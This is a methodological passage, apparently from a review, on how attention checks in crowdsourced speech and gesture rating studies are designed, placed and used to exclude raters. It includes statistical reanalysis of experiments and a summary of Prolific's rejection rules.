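Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez recommend running a study both with and without a check to find out whether the check matters. Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues had already done this for speech in 2015, in *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*. They recruited 179 workers through Crowdee, a German mobile crowdsourcing platform, and compared the workers' ratings with laboratory ratings.

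The material was 200 recordings of German sentences with the kinds of faults that telephone networks cause. It covered 50 conditions, each a fault or combination of faults, such as background noise or lost data. Each condition had four recordings by different speakers. Laboratory listeners had already given each recording 24 ratings.

The workers first took a hearing and headphone test and completed a training session with 12 examples of faults. They then rated speech from 1 to 5 in jobs of five recordings each, and had to hear each recording to the end before answering. The platform assigned every worker to one of four groups. One group had no checks, while the other three had a sixth recording in each job as a trap.

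In the spoken-appeal group, the trap began with four seconds of ordinary speech. A new voice then interrupted, said that the Crowdee team wanted people to work "conscientiously and attentively", and asked the listener to choose a particular answer. The screen and the scale were the same as for any other recording.

The other two groups heard speech with animal sounds inserted in the middle and at the end. In the low-effort group, workers only had to pick the animal they had just heard from a list shown with the trap. In the high-effort group, workers rated the trap on the usual scale, and at the end of the job they had to name every animal they had heard in any of the recordings, so someone who hadn't been listening would have to play them all again.

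The designs tested whether people work harder when they feel that their work matters, and whether they cheat less when hiding the cheating takes as much effort as doing the job. Naderi and colleagues expected the spoken appeal to work best, followed by the high-effort trap, the low-effort trap and no trap.

They compared each group with the laboratory in three ways. The rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the recordings in the same order. The root-mean-square deviation is a typical gap between the crowd's MOS and the laboratory's, with large gaps counting extra. For each condition, the researchers also checked whether the 95% confidence intervals around the two averages overlapped. (A confidence interval shows how uncertain an average is, given the number of ratings and how much they vary.)

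| Group | Rank correlation with laboratory | Deviation, in MOS points | Conditions that overlap, out of 50 | Responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trap | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 | None (no trap to fail) |
| Spoken appeal with instruction | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 | 2 |
| Low-effort animal sound | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 | 1 |
| High-effort animal sound | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 | 46 |

All three groups with traps agreed with the laboratory somewhat better than the group without. The deviations followed the order the researchers had predicted, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the differences are small. The spoken appeal reduced the deviation by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

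The researchers report one significant difference, between the 35 overlapping conditions in the spoken-appeal group and the 27 in the group with no trap (p = 0.023). This p-value is too low because it was calculated as if 27 out of 50 were a fixed standard, although that count is itself uncertain. An ordinary test that allows for uncertainty in both groups gives a p of about 0.10, but it isn't ideal either, because it ignores that both groups rated the same 50 conditions.

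A later account of the experiment, Deutsche Telekom's *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017), adds that the workers without traps didn't finish all their jobs in time, while the other groups collected 24 ratings for every recording. Fewer ratings make averages less precise, which would tend to lower the correlation and raise the deviation of the group without traps even if its workers were just as attentive. Fewer ratings would also widen the confidence intervals, which favours that group by making overlap more likely. The missing ratings may not explain everything, since Naderi and colleagues also plotted agreement against the number of ratings and found that the spoken-appeal group needed fewer to get close to the laboratory's scores.

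If the spoken appeal helped, it must have changed how people worked, because it removed almost no data. Each group had to complete 960 jobs to rate 200 recordings 24 times each, with five recordings per job. The spoken appeal led to two rejections, and each removed only the ratings from that job. The high-effort trap led to 46 rejections, so some of that group's better agreement could come from filtering. The trap could also have removed good ratings, because naming every animal at the end of a job is partly a memory test.

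The experiment gives weak evidence of reactivity in the ratings themselves, but in a direction that researchers would welcome. Naderi and colleagues think the message made workers feel that their work was important. It also gave them a reason for the check, which helped in the survey by Silber and colleagues. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since no group heard only the appeal or only the instruction.

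No trap resolved a larger disagreement between the crowd's ratings and the laboratory's. In nine of the 50 conditions, all four groups differed from the laboratory by about half a point. Workers were especially likely to give lower scores to speech limited to the narrow frequency range of an old telephone line. This could be due to noisy surroundings or playback on a phone, and a check can't fix either.

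An experiment like this on generated output needs many raters. Suppose that raters prefer one model 65% of the time without checks and 70% of the time with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 1,400 choices in each group, or about 90 raters making 15 choices each. The true number would be higher because choices by the same person tend to be alike. Jonell and colleagues had 24 raters in each of their groups.

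### Looking like a trial without hiding

The spoken appeal met almost all of the resemblance principle's criteria. It used the same screen and scale as a real trial and began with the same kind of speech. Although listeners were told outright that it was an attention check, the group that heard it produced the results closest to the laboratory's. A check can therefore resemble the task without being concealed, so resemblance and concealment need separate arguments.

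Jonell and colleagues also combined a familiar screen with an open instruction. A gold stimulus resembles a real trial and is concealed. The low-effort animal question had its own list of answers, unlike a real trial, and was obviously a check. Hauser and Schwarz's sports question looked ordinary at first, but an attentive reader soon found that it was a trick.

Disguising a check makes people fail it more often. In *It's a Trap!*, Muller, Thomas and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 3,539 members of a US survey panel to plain checks, disguised checks or none. The plain version of their first check told people which answer to select. The disguised version put the same instruction after the sentence "Political issues are important to many people." The failure rate was 7% for the plain version and 13% for the disguised one.

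The extra failures could be careless people whom the plain version missed, or attentive people who took the opening sentence for the question. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, 2025) provides evidence on this from survey experiments. If a check separates attentive people from inattentive ones, an experimental treatment should have more effect on those who pass, because they took it in. The average treatment effect was 0.05, and it was 0.04 stronger among people who passed a blunt check than among those who failed. With subtle checks there was no significant difference (p = 0.71), so many of the people who failed them were probably paying attention.

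Making checks resemble the task is still worthwhile because only a check inside the video tests whether the rater is watching. This reason has little to do with reactivity, and it holds even if every rater recognises the check.

### Very bad items and unexplained faults

A check could also affect the ratings of people who don't recognise it as a check. A rater who has just given a badly spoiled clip a 1 may be more generous to the next mediocre clip. If this raises the scores of weak models more than those of good ones, the measured gap between them shrinks. A weak model's MOS might rise from 2 to 2.6, while a good model's rises only from 4 to 4.1. Scores would also be harder to compare across studies that use different checks. This shift would not occur in preference tasks, because they have no rating scale.

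A direct test would have raters score the same stimuli with and without very bad items among them. The experiment by Naderi and colleagues offers an indirect hint, because its high-effort group rated speech with animal noises in it on the usual scale. If these traps had made workers more generous to everything else, more conditions should have scored clearly above the laboratory's average in that group than in the group with no traps. Four did, compared with six in the group with no traps. But a sentence with a dog barking in it may not seem like very low quality, and all the workers had heard examples of the main faults in training, so they had some idea of how bad the recordings could be.

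Unexplained faults could also frustrate raters. Jonell and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the distorted clips in the *Gesticulator* study had this effect. Raters might have taken the planted faults for sloppy work by the researchers.

Survey researchers have measured irritation directly, though with written checks. In the study by Muller and colleagues, between 4% and 10% of people reacted negatively, depending on the check and whether they had passed it. Confusion was more common. Of those who passed, 16% were at least somewhat confused about the purpose of a check that asked them to show they were still reading. The figure was 24% for another check, described in its own text as "an open item to confirm correct response presentation".

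The number of checks seems to matter too. In the first of three studies in *Attention check items do not bother participants*, people liked a survey less if it was made up entirely of checks than if it had none. In the other two, with about 800 people each, this effect appeared only when checks made up more than half of the survey. The proportion was well below half in the study by Jonell and colleagues (six of 21 trials) and in the speech experiment (one recording in six). But the survey checks were written instructions, which are plainly deliberate, so we can infer little from these results about how people react to a fault that looks like an accident.

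### Leaving check responses out of the results

Researchers leave responses to checks out of the analysis because those responses don't measure the model. A rater who sets a slider to 15 because a message said to has expressed no opinion about the motion. If a model had 20 real scores averaging 60 out of 100, adding that one response would lower its average to 57.9. A low score for a spoiled clip reflects the damage the researchers did, and a tie between two copies of the same video can't show which model is better.

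Repeated items are a partial exception. The first score is an ordinary rating and can stay in the data, but counting the second as well would give that stimulus extra weight.

Jonell and colleagues excluded all attention-check responses from their analysis of the real trials. The 24 raters in each group made 15 real comparisons each, or 360 per group. After dropping the few that raters had reported as broken, the researchers analysed 359 comparisons from Prolific, 360 from MTurk and 358 from the laboratory.

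They also made the checks from videos that appeared nowhere else in the study. Otherwise a rater might see a clip with a message across it in a check and then find it familiar when judging it in a real trial. Naderi and colleagues, however, made their traps from 40 of the 200 recordings that workers were also rating, so some workers in the spoken-appeal group would have heard the first four seconds of a recording in a trap and also rated it in full. Leaving out the response to a trap doesn't undo any effect the trap had on later ratings.

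## Where checks go, how many there are and when a rater is excluded

An attention check tests a rater only at the moment it appears. Someone who passes one on trial 3 may have stopped paying attention by trial 12, so researchers must decide where in the session to put the checks and how many to use. They also need an exclusion rule that sets how many failures, or what pattern of failures, will lead them to drop a rater's data. These decisions depend on each other. For example, if the rule allows one failure, raters who lose interest can be excluded only if they see at least two more checks afterward.

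### Placement schemes

Jonell and colleagues divided their 21 trials into four segments and put one explicit-instruction check at a random place in each. Raters couldn't predict where the next check would be, but the segments limited the gaps between checks. If the segments had 5, 5, 5 and 6 trials, at most nine trials came between two of these checks. If the four checks had been placed at random across the whole session, a rater could have gone through 17 trials in a row without one.

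Two of the four checks had a written message and two had a spoken one. If the written checks had always come first, a higher failure rate on the later checks could have come from either the spoken messages or tiredness. The researchers avoided this ambiguity by ordering the checks with a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. In the example below, each row is the order for one group of raters.

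| Order | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written A | Spoken A | Written B | Spoken B |
| 2 | Spoken A | Written B | Spoken B | Written A |
| 3 | Written B | Spoken B | Written A | Spoken A |
| 4 | Spoken B | Written A | Spoken A | Written B |

If equal numbers of raters get each row, every check appears equally often in every segment. Each of the study's three groups had 24 raters, so six could take each row. The groups shared the same 24 fixed trial orders, so trial order can't explain a difference between them. However, a Latin square doesn't necessarily balance which check follows which. In this one, Spoken A comes straight after Written A in three of the four rows.

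Deichler and colleagues used a Latin square to balance gesture models rather than attention checks. Each clip had three versions, and a rater in group g saw clip i in version (i + g) mod 3, where "mod 3" is the remainder after division by 3. Each rater saw every clip once, and across the three groups every clip appeared in every version.

In their study, Jonell and colleagues always placed the two identical pairs at trials 10 and 16. With fixed positions, every rater is checked at the same point in the session, but workers could tell each other online where the checks are.

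In the human-likeness studies of the 2022 GENEA challenge, which Kucherenko describes, each rater saw ten pages, with eight videos per page, and four attention checks. The organisers placed the checks at random, but never put more than one on a page or replaced a motion-capture video with a check. Every page included a motion-capture video as a reference to help raters keep their scores consistent.

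Random placement leaves some raters almost unchecked late in the session. Four checks can be placed on ten pages in 210 ways, and 55 of these put at most one check in the last five pages. Raters were removed after failing two checks, so about 26% of them could have ignored the whole second half without reaching that limit.

Speech researchers usually split the work into short tasks and check each one. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, describe free software for running listening tests on MTurk under an International Telecommunication Union standard. A typical task has about 12 clips to rate, plus a trapping question (a clip with a spoken instruction) and a gold stimulus. If listeners compare pairs of clips, the trap can be an identical pair. A listener who rates 84 clips completes seven tasks, each with both checks,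 so one who loses interest during the third task still has at least eight checks to come.

*The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), a contest between models that remove background noise from speech, also put one trap and one gold stimulus in each group of clips. Every hour, listeners had to compare gold samples to show that their surroundings were still suitable. Naderi and Cutler repeat a similar test after 30 minutes. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) recommends that each task have about ten clips and include both traps and gold questions.

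Machine translation researchers use more checks because they look for a statistical pattern instead of counting failures. Haq and colleagues made about 20 of the 100 items in each job exact or damaged copies of other translations. They showed the rest in document order where possible, which limited how freely they could shuffle the items. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) used only four control items in a file of 44: one good translation, one bad one and a repeat of each. Four scores give little evidence about one rater, so its researchers pooled each rater's control items before testing them. They tested whether the rater scored repeats consistently and whether the rater scored good translations differently from bad ones. They ran the consistency test on all the control items but excluded raters based only on the results for bad translations,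 which should stand out most to a consistent rater.

### A rater who stops paying attention at trial 15

Suppose a rater watches the first 14 trials of a 21-trial session properly and ignores the rest, making a third of their answers worthless. The study has four explicit-instruction checks, and the researchers remove raters after either one or two failures.

With one check in each segment of 5, 5, 5 and 6 trials, the rater passes the first two checks and always fails the last one, which comes in trials 16 to 21. The third check comes in trials 11 to 15, and the rater fails it only if it falls on trial 15, a 1 in 5 chance. A one-failure rule therefore always removes this rater, while a two-failure rule does so only 20% of the time.

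If the four checks are placed completely at random among the 21 trials, there are 5,985 possible placements. In 1,001 of these, all four checks fall in the first 14 trials and the rater passes them all. In another 2,548, exactly one check falls in the last seven trials and the rater fails only that one. The one-failure rule therefore removes the rater 83% of the time, and the two-failure rule 41%.

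The table gives the same calculation for raters who stop earlier or later.

| Rater ignores everything from | Segments, one failure | Segments, two failures | Random, one failure | Random, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 11 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Trial 15 | 100% | 20% | 83% | 41% |
| Trial 18 | 67% | 0% | 60% | 15% |

In these examples, placing checks by segment always works better than random placement under the one-failure rule. Under the two-failure rule, it works better if the rater stops paying attention by trial 13, but worse if the rater stops later. This is because segments keep the checks apart, while random placement sometimes puts two near the end.

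Researchers who want to forgive one failure could put two checks near the end. With one check in trials 1 to 7, one in trials 8 to 14 and two in trials 15 to 21, the two-failure rule removes every rater who stops paying attention at trial 15 and 29% of those who stop at trial 18. A rater who is careless throughout still fails all four checks, so moving one check later loses little.

All these figures assume that a rater never passes a check after losing interest. If a rater who loses interest at trial 15 clicks at random from then on and has a one-in-four chance of passing each check, the one-failure rule with segments removes them 79% of the time instead of always, and the two-failure rule 11% of the time instead of 20%. The calculation also leaves out the identical pairs and assumes that attention stops completely and doesn't return, though many raters probably drift in and out. A rater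 who is inattentive on a random 30% of trials would fail at least one of four checks 76% of the time and at least two 35% of the time, wherever the checks are.

#### The cost to attentive raters

A strict exclusion rule catches more careless raters but also removes more attentive ones. If an attentive rater has an independent 5% chance of failing each check by accident, the chance of failing at least one of four checks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and the chance of failing at least two is 1.4%. In a study with 200 attentive raters, excluding anyone who fails one check would remove about 37 of them, while excluding only those who fail two or more would remove about three.

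Slips aren't always independent. A rater whose speakers stop working will miss every spoken message from then on, and missing two is enough to be excluded under the two-failure rule. If the researchers record which checks each rater failed, they can at least see when someone passed every written check and failed every spoken one.

Adding checks makes the one-failure rule exclude a larger share of attentive raters. With seven checks and the same 5% slip rate, it would remove 30% of them, compared with 4.4% under the two-failure rule.

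### Early or late in the session

The polling company YouGov tested whether a check's position affects how many people pass it. In a survey that took a median of about eight minutes, YouGov randomly assigned people to see the same attention check either about 30 seconds in or after a median of about five and a half minutes. The check was a question about interest in politics, with an instruction to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested".

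YouGov found that placing the check late in the survey raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points (p < 0.01), although it had expected fatigue to lower the rate. This may be because some of the least interested people quit before they reached the late check. People may also have needed a few minutes to settle into the survey, or the wording, which asked whether they were "still reading closely", may have suited the late position better.

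The experiment also varied the formatting by showing half of the respondents a line break between the instruction and the question about politics. Removing the line break raised the pass rate by about 7 points too (p < 0.05). It helped mainly people with small screens, who could otherwise see the question without the instruction above it. Phone users made up 61% of respondents. YouGov couldn't assign screen sizes at random, but its analysis adjusted for age, ethnicity, gender and education.

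The formatting result probably applies to any check with text on the page. The position result is harder to apply to rating studies because the survey had only text questions and no generated stimuli. Five and a half minutes into a GENEA study, a rater is still in the first quarter of the session, so the survey's "late" check is weak evidence about fatigue after 20 minutes of nearly identical videos. Jonell and colleagues spread their checks across a session of generated gestures, but only three of their 72 raters failed an explicit-instruction check, too few to compare early and late checks.

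A check at the end can't affect the ratings before it. In the 100 survey studies that Lundmark analysed, the check came after the experiment, possibly for this reason. But a rater who was careless in the middle and alert at the end would pass, so a single final check is poor protection for a long rating session.

### Early or late in the stimulus

In the 2022 GENEA Challenge, the organisers delayed the attention-check message by a few seconds to catch raters who watched only the start of each video. Those raters would have passed if the message had appeared immediately. A human-likeness session had 80 clips, which lasted 9.5 seconds on average, so someone who watched three seconds of each would save almost nine minutes in a session that took a median of 28.

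The timing matters more in longer videos. If the message always appears four seconds into a 35-second clip, a rater who watches only the first five seconds will pass every time. That rater would miss the message about 86% of the time if it appeared at a random moment, and every time if it always appeared in the second half.

If the message always appears at the same point in the clip, raters who notice the pattern can jump to that point, look for the text and skip the rest. Varying when it appears within the second half of the clip makes this harder. The message also has to stay up long enough to read.

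Researchers can also stop raters from skipping. Deichler and colleagues turned off the playback controls and locked the rating buttons until at least 85% of the clip had played. Naderi and Cutler's software rejects a task if the listener hasn't played every clip in full. Locking the buttons ensures that the clip runs, but the rater may be looking at another window, so a message late in the clip is still useful. The lock also makes the message fairer, because an attentive rater who decides early can't answer before it appears. With an 85% lock on a ten-second clip, the message would have to start before 8.5 seconds.

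### Exclusion rules in use

Some researchers exclude a rater after a single failed check. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) compared how well people and AI models can tell what someone in a picture is looking at. Each person judged 45 test pictures and seven attention checks in random order. The checks were the easiest pictures, and a person's data counted only if they got all seven right. Three of the seven had already appeared as practice trials with feedback.

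People who passed all seven checks were right about 99.3% of the time on test pictures of the same difficulty. If they were equally accurate on the checks, a careful person would get all seven right about 95% of the time, and the rule would wrongly exclude the other 5%. That error rate is modest, but the pictures had correct answers. The rate would be much higher with gold stimuli or identical pairs, where attentive raters often disagree with the expected answer.

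*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also seems to have excluded people for failing one of three checks. The checks were simple facts and instructions spread through a session that lasted 53 minutes on average. The rule excluded only four of 424 people. Prolific had pre-qualified all 424 for AI evaluation work. If they had failed each check 5% of the time, the rule would have excluded about 60 of them, so attentive people can clearly pass easy checks much more than 95% of the time.

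The rules below also differ in what happens to the rater's pay, which researchers can decide separately from whether to use the data.

| Study | Checks in a session or task | What leads to exclusion | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonell and colleagues | Six in 21 trials | Nothing | Online raters lost a bonus unless they passed most of the explicit-instruction checks |
| Kucherenko | Four in 10 or 40 pages | Two failures | None after two failures |
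| Naderi and Cutler | One trap and one gold stimulus with about 12 clips | One failure of either, for that task | Rejected for failing the trap, but not for failing the gold stimulus |
| Haq and colleagues | About 20 in 100 translations | Scores that don't separate damaged copies from exact ones | Decided separately, after looking at average score changes |
| *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* | Seven in 52 pictures | One failure | Everyone received full pay |

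Jonell and colleagues kept every rater because they wanted to compare how attentive the three groups were. Removing those who failed the checks would have hidden the difference they were looking for.

Naderi and Cutler have good reason to treat the two checks differently. The trap tells listeners exactly what to do, so someone who fails it has little excuse. A listener may misjudge a gold stimulus because of poor equipment or a different opinion, so the software accepts the work but leaves out the ratings. It does the same when the listener's surroundings fail the listening test or the ratings hardly vary. In five runs of one listening test, the software approved an average of 89% of submissions.

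Their one-failure rule is also less harsh than it looks, because it removes only one short task. A listener who fails a check in one of seven tasks keeps the other six, whereas a GENEA rater who fails twice loses a session of about 25 minutes.

Haq and colleagues' filter was much stricter. Of the 225 workers who read the translations, the researchers approved the work of 47, and 42 passed the statistical test. Of the 242 who listened to the translations, they approved the work of 52, and 48 passed. They gave the rejected jobs to new workers and based the final rankings only on workers who passed the test.

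Excluding a rater also discards the work they did before losing interest, which is 14 good trials for the rater who lost interest at trial 15. Jonell and colleagues mention an earlier study of emotion in videos that checked rating quality during the session and stopped a rater when it fell below a threshold. This limits the number of bad ratings, and researchers can keep the good ratings from before that if there are enough checks to tell roughly when the problem began.

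### What Prolific allows

Prolific lets researchers exclude anyone's data from an analysis, but it limits when they can reject a submission, which means refusing to pay for it. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, they may reject someone who fails one attention check in a study shorter than five minutes, or more than one in a study of five minutes or longer. Almost every rating session described so far lasts at least five minutes, so researchers who exclude raters after one failure usually have to pay for data they won't use.

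Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* also limits checks to explicit instructions and nonsensical statements, such as a claim to swim across the Atlantic to work every day. An instruction must state exactly what to do, be easy to see or hear, and not require the rater to remember anything. If the instruction is in a video or recording, the rater must be able to answer during playback. The GENEA messages meet these requirements if the rating controls are on the same page as the video.

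Most other kinds of check don't seem to be valid grounds for rejection on Prolific. A gold stimulus, an identical pair or a repeated item contains neither an instruction nor a nonsensical statement, so Prolific would probably treat a wrong answer as failing an "internal measure", which lets researchers exclude the data but not withhold payment. A content question asked after the clip isn't valid grounds either, because it relies on memory.

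Comprehension checks, which test whether someone has understood the instructions, have separate rules. They must come at the start, with the instructions still available, and people must get at least two attempts. Researchers can ask someone who fails twice to leave the study but cannot reject them for it.

Researchers can reject a rater for working too fast only if the rater's total time is at least three standard deviations below the mean. This rule may exclude nobody. If sessions average 28 minutes with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the cutoff is minus 2 minutes. Researchers can't reject raters for being slow or for spending too little time on one page.

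These limits protect raters from more than the loss of one payment, because Prolific counts rejections against them and removes people who get too many. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* also limits rejections in each study. Researchers who want to exceed that limit must send the support team the suspect answers and a screenshot of any attention check involved. If researchers don't act on a submission within 21 days, Prolific approves it automatically.

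Researchers can choose to have automatic approval start much sooner. In one study for *Hey, guess what* (2026), which examines what people and language models infer to be typical, nine people failed the attention checks. Because the researchers had turned on automatic approval, they could reject only the one whom Prolific had flagged for finishing too quickly. They paid the other eight but excluded their answers. In another part of the project, which had six checks among 30 to 32 questions, they recruited replacements until 540 people had passed.

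A strict exclusion rule makes a study more expensive when excluded raters have to be replaced. Suppose a GENEA-style study needs 121 attentive raters and pays each £6, and that an attentive rater has a 5% chance of failing each of four checks. Under the two-failure rule, the researchers would need to recruit about two extra people. Under the one-failure rule, they would need about 28 extra and would have to pay all but about two of them, which would add roughly £150 before Prolific's fees.

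Some researchers threaten to withhold pay but don't do it. Jonell and colleagues told their laboratory raters that they would lose their cinema ticket if they failed too many checks, though everyone would have received one. The researchers in the gaze study gave a similar warning and paid everyone. Lundmark shows an alternative in which the survey first promises full payment whatever people answer, then asks them whether researchers should include their data.

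### Raters removed and kept in the GENEA challenges

Raters in the 2020 GENEA Challenge had to pass all three of their attention checks. The organisers kept 125 people in each of the two studies. They excluded 23 (16% of participants) from the human-likeness study and 40 (24%) from the study of how well gestures suited the speech. If attentive raters accidentally failed 5% of checks, this rule would exclude 14% of them, so accidents could explain most of the exclusions in the human-likeness study.

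The 2022 figures suggest that accidental failures are less common than that. The organisers used four checks and removed anyone who failed two or more. The two human-likeness studies kept 121 and 150 raters, and only one of the 271 had failed a check. In the two studies of gestures and speech, 10 of the 247 raters kept in the first and 14 of the 304 kept in the second had failed one.

In the analysis, 25 of the 822 sessions included one failure, so raters failed 25 of 3,288 checks, or 0.8%. This is a lower bound on how often attentive raters slip, because the analysis excluded anyone who failed twice. If the true rate was near 1%, a one-failure rule would have removed only about 4% of attentive raters, and the two-failure rule fewer than one in 1,000. With clear instructions inside the video, a one-failure rule may remove far fewer attentive raters than the 18.5% in the earlier example.

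Kucherenko and colleagues report that the organisers kept the two-failure rule in 2023, again used four checks per rater, and did not pay those who failed two or more. That year's challenge had 200 raters in the human-likeness study, 600 in the study of gestures and speech, and 423 in a study of how well a character's movements suited the other person in a conversation.

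## Pass rates of in-lab and online raters

After two earlier gesture studies had discarded 28% and 43% of their raters, Jonell and colleagues tested whether people rating generated gestures pay more attention in a laboratory than online. They gave the same task to 24 people in a laboratory, 24 on Prolific and 24 on MTurk. Almost everyone passed the explicit-instruction checks, and the only three people who failed one were in the laboratory. Many researchers expect people to pay more attention there because there are fewer distractions and often an experimenter in the room.

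### One task, three groups of raters

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected laboratory raters to differ from online raters in which gesture model they preferred, to pass more attention checks and to agree more with one another. (They later changed their measure of agreement from Cohen's kappa to the ICC, and dropped a fourth hypothesis that had become irrelevant.)

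Both models were versions of *Gesticulator*. One used the sound and meaning of the speech and could produce complex gestures. The other used only the sound and mostly produced beats, which are simple movements in time with the voice.

The laboratory raters answered a Facebook post and all lived in Stockholm. They used the same laptop in the same room, wore headphones and had a researcher with them throughout. On Prolific, the researchers used filters to recruit people of similar age, gender, education and employment. On MTurk, which had no adequate filters for this, they required workers to be in the United States, have completed at least 10,000 tasks and have an approval rate of at least 98%.

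| | Laboratory | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 28 | 28 | 41 |
| Women / men / other | 10 / 13 / 1 | 10 / 13 / 1 | 12 / 11 / 1 |
| With a degree | 96% | 96% | 58% |
| Current students | 66% | 46% | 0% |
| Nationalities | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Reward | Cinema ticket worth about $9.40 | $3.90 and a $5.50 bonus | $3.90 and a $5.50 bonus |

The comparison between the laboratory and Prolific shows the effect of setting more clearly, because the two groups of people were similar. The MTurk workers were older and less educated than the laboratory participants, so an effect of age or experience could hide an opposite effect of setting.

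Of the 72 raters, 69 passed all four explicit-instruction checks and the other three failed one each. The online raters passed all 192 of their checks, and the laboratory raters passed 93 of 96. All three failures were on written messages, possibly because headphones made the spoken messages hard to miss, while a rater can easily look away from a screen. But if the two kinds of message were equally hard, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three failures were on written ones.

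Of the 72 raters, 32 (44%) failed at least one of the two identical pairs, again with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.91). If a rater's two answers were independent, that corresponds to getting about one pair in four wrong. In the same session, 4% of raters failed an explicit instruction, so the type of check mattered far more than where the raters were.

### How much 72 raters can show

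Jonell and colleagues concluded that the three groups did not differ on the explicit-instruction checks. One could also read the same data as evidence that the laboratory raters were less attentive. If the setting made no difference, the chance that all three people who failed would come from the laboratory is

(24 × 23 × 22) / (72 × 71 × 70) = 0.034.

This is the p-value of an exact test that merges the two online groups. Merging them is defensible because the researchers' hypothesis compared laboratory raters with online raters. However, they had predicted the opposite result and analysed three groups rather than two. Three failures on Prolific and none elsewhere would have been as striking, and the chance of all three falling in the same group, whichever it was, is 0.10. The merged result also depends on one person, because with two laboratory failures instead of three, p would be 0.11.

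None of the 48 online raters failed a check, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. If 6% of such raters would fail at least one of the four checks, a sample of 48 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. Three of the 24 laboratory raters failed, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 32%.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher, Sulik, who expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. If 5% of the online raters had been careless enough to fail a check, the study would have had a 9% chance of finding none of them, and at 10% the chance would have been under 1%. The result is therefore good evidence against a 10% failure rate among raters like these, but not against a 5% rate.

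The results for the identical pairs are compatible with a larger difference between laboratory and online raters. Even if 44% of raters had failed in every group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −24 to +24 percentage points. Researchers would need about 160 raters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 45%.

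#### Preferences, agreement and time

The groups' preferences between the two models did not differ significantly (p = 0.77), and they matched the result of the original *Gesticulator* study. Jonell and colleagues report a statistical power of 95%, but they don't say what size of difference that figure applies to.

A rough calculation suggests that a group could contain many careless raters without its preference differing significantly from the other groups'. Each group made about 360 choices. The difference between two groups' preferences would have a margin of error of about 7 points even if all the choices were independent, and choices by the same person are not. In a two-way choice with a true preference of 70%, about 35% of the raters in one group would have to answer at random to lower its result by 7 points.

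The researchers also found no significant difference in how well raters agreed with one another or with themselves. They based this on overlapping 95% confidence intervals for the ICC, which is a lenient standard because intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level. If two independent estimates have equally wide intervals, the intervals stop overlapping only when p falls to about 0.006.

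Raters in the three groups took about the same time per trial (p = 0.54), although times varied more on MTurk. The only clear difference was that raters in the laboratory wrote significantly longer optional comments at the end than those on either platform. Jonell and colleagues suggest that laboratory raters may have been more committed to the task. They may also have felt obliged to write more because a researcher was in the room. Either way, a long comment is weak evidence that a rater watched the videos carefully.

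These results give no sign that online raters did worse, and the explicit-instruction checks would probably have exposed a large difference. But the results are only weak evidence that the groups were equal. To test for equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out one that large.

### Supervision, rewards and screening

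Jonell and colleagues also ran the two groups under different conditions, which they acknowledge could have affected the results. The laboratory raters had a researcher nearby and thought they could lose their cinema ticket, while the online raters were unsupervised and could lose their bonus.

Supervision is a common reason for trusting laboratory ratings. In *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality*, Werner, Beskow and Deichler (2024) had 30 people rate gestures on an ordinary screen and in a headset. Three of the four sets of gestures came from the models ranked highest for human-likeness in the 2023 GENEA Challenge, and the fourth was motion capture. A researcher observed every session, answered questions and made sure participants paid attention. Supervision may work well, but an observer can see only whether someone is facing the screen. The three laboratory raters who missed a written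 message in the study by Jonell and colleagues did so with a researcher in the room. Werner and colleagues had no online group, so their study can't show whether supervision made a difference.

On MTurk, the entry requirements screened out some inattentive workers whom checks would otherwise have had to catch. A worker with 10,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate has had a lot of practice following instructions, and probably spotting attention checks. But the approval rate may be a weaker sign of careful work than it seems. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (2026) explains that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of their answers. A careless worker who mostly takes academic studies can therefore keep a high approval rate.

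Pass rates can depend heavily on whether they include people who failed an initial screening. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) compared MTurk with Prime Panels, a service that recruits from other online panels. Everyone first took a short screening test, and Prime Panels participants stayed in the study even if they failed. Among people who passed the screening, 90% on MTurk and 78% on Prime Panels passed all four attention checks in the survey, compared with 45% of the Prime Panels participants who failed the screening.

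### Students, MTurk workers and laboratory subjects

Jonell and colleagues cite three survey experiments from 2016, with much larger groups, in which MTurk workers passed attention checks more often than university students. They call the students in-lab participants but note that the students used their own computers without supervision. The experiments therefore compared two online groups, only one of which was a paid crowd.

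In the first experiment, the check was a question about sports with a hidden instruction to type a set phrase instead of answering. Of 396 workers, 95% passed, compared with 39% of 85 students. The workers might have recognised this question from other surveys, so the second experiment used a new one about personality. This time, 96% of workers and 26% of students passed. In both experiments, however, the long block of text and the box for typing could have alerted participants to the hidden instruction.

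The third experiment removed these clues. A short introduction told people to mark the first two answers to the next question, which asked about political parties. Only 25.5% of workers and 2.2% of students did so. A group can therefore do badly on an unfamiliar check even if it does very well on familiar ones, which is a reason for caution about the 95% in the first experiment.

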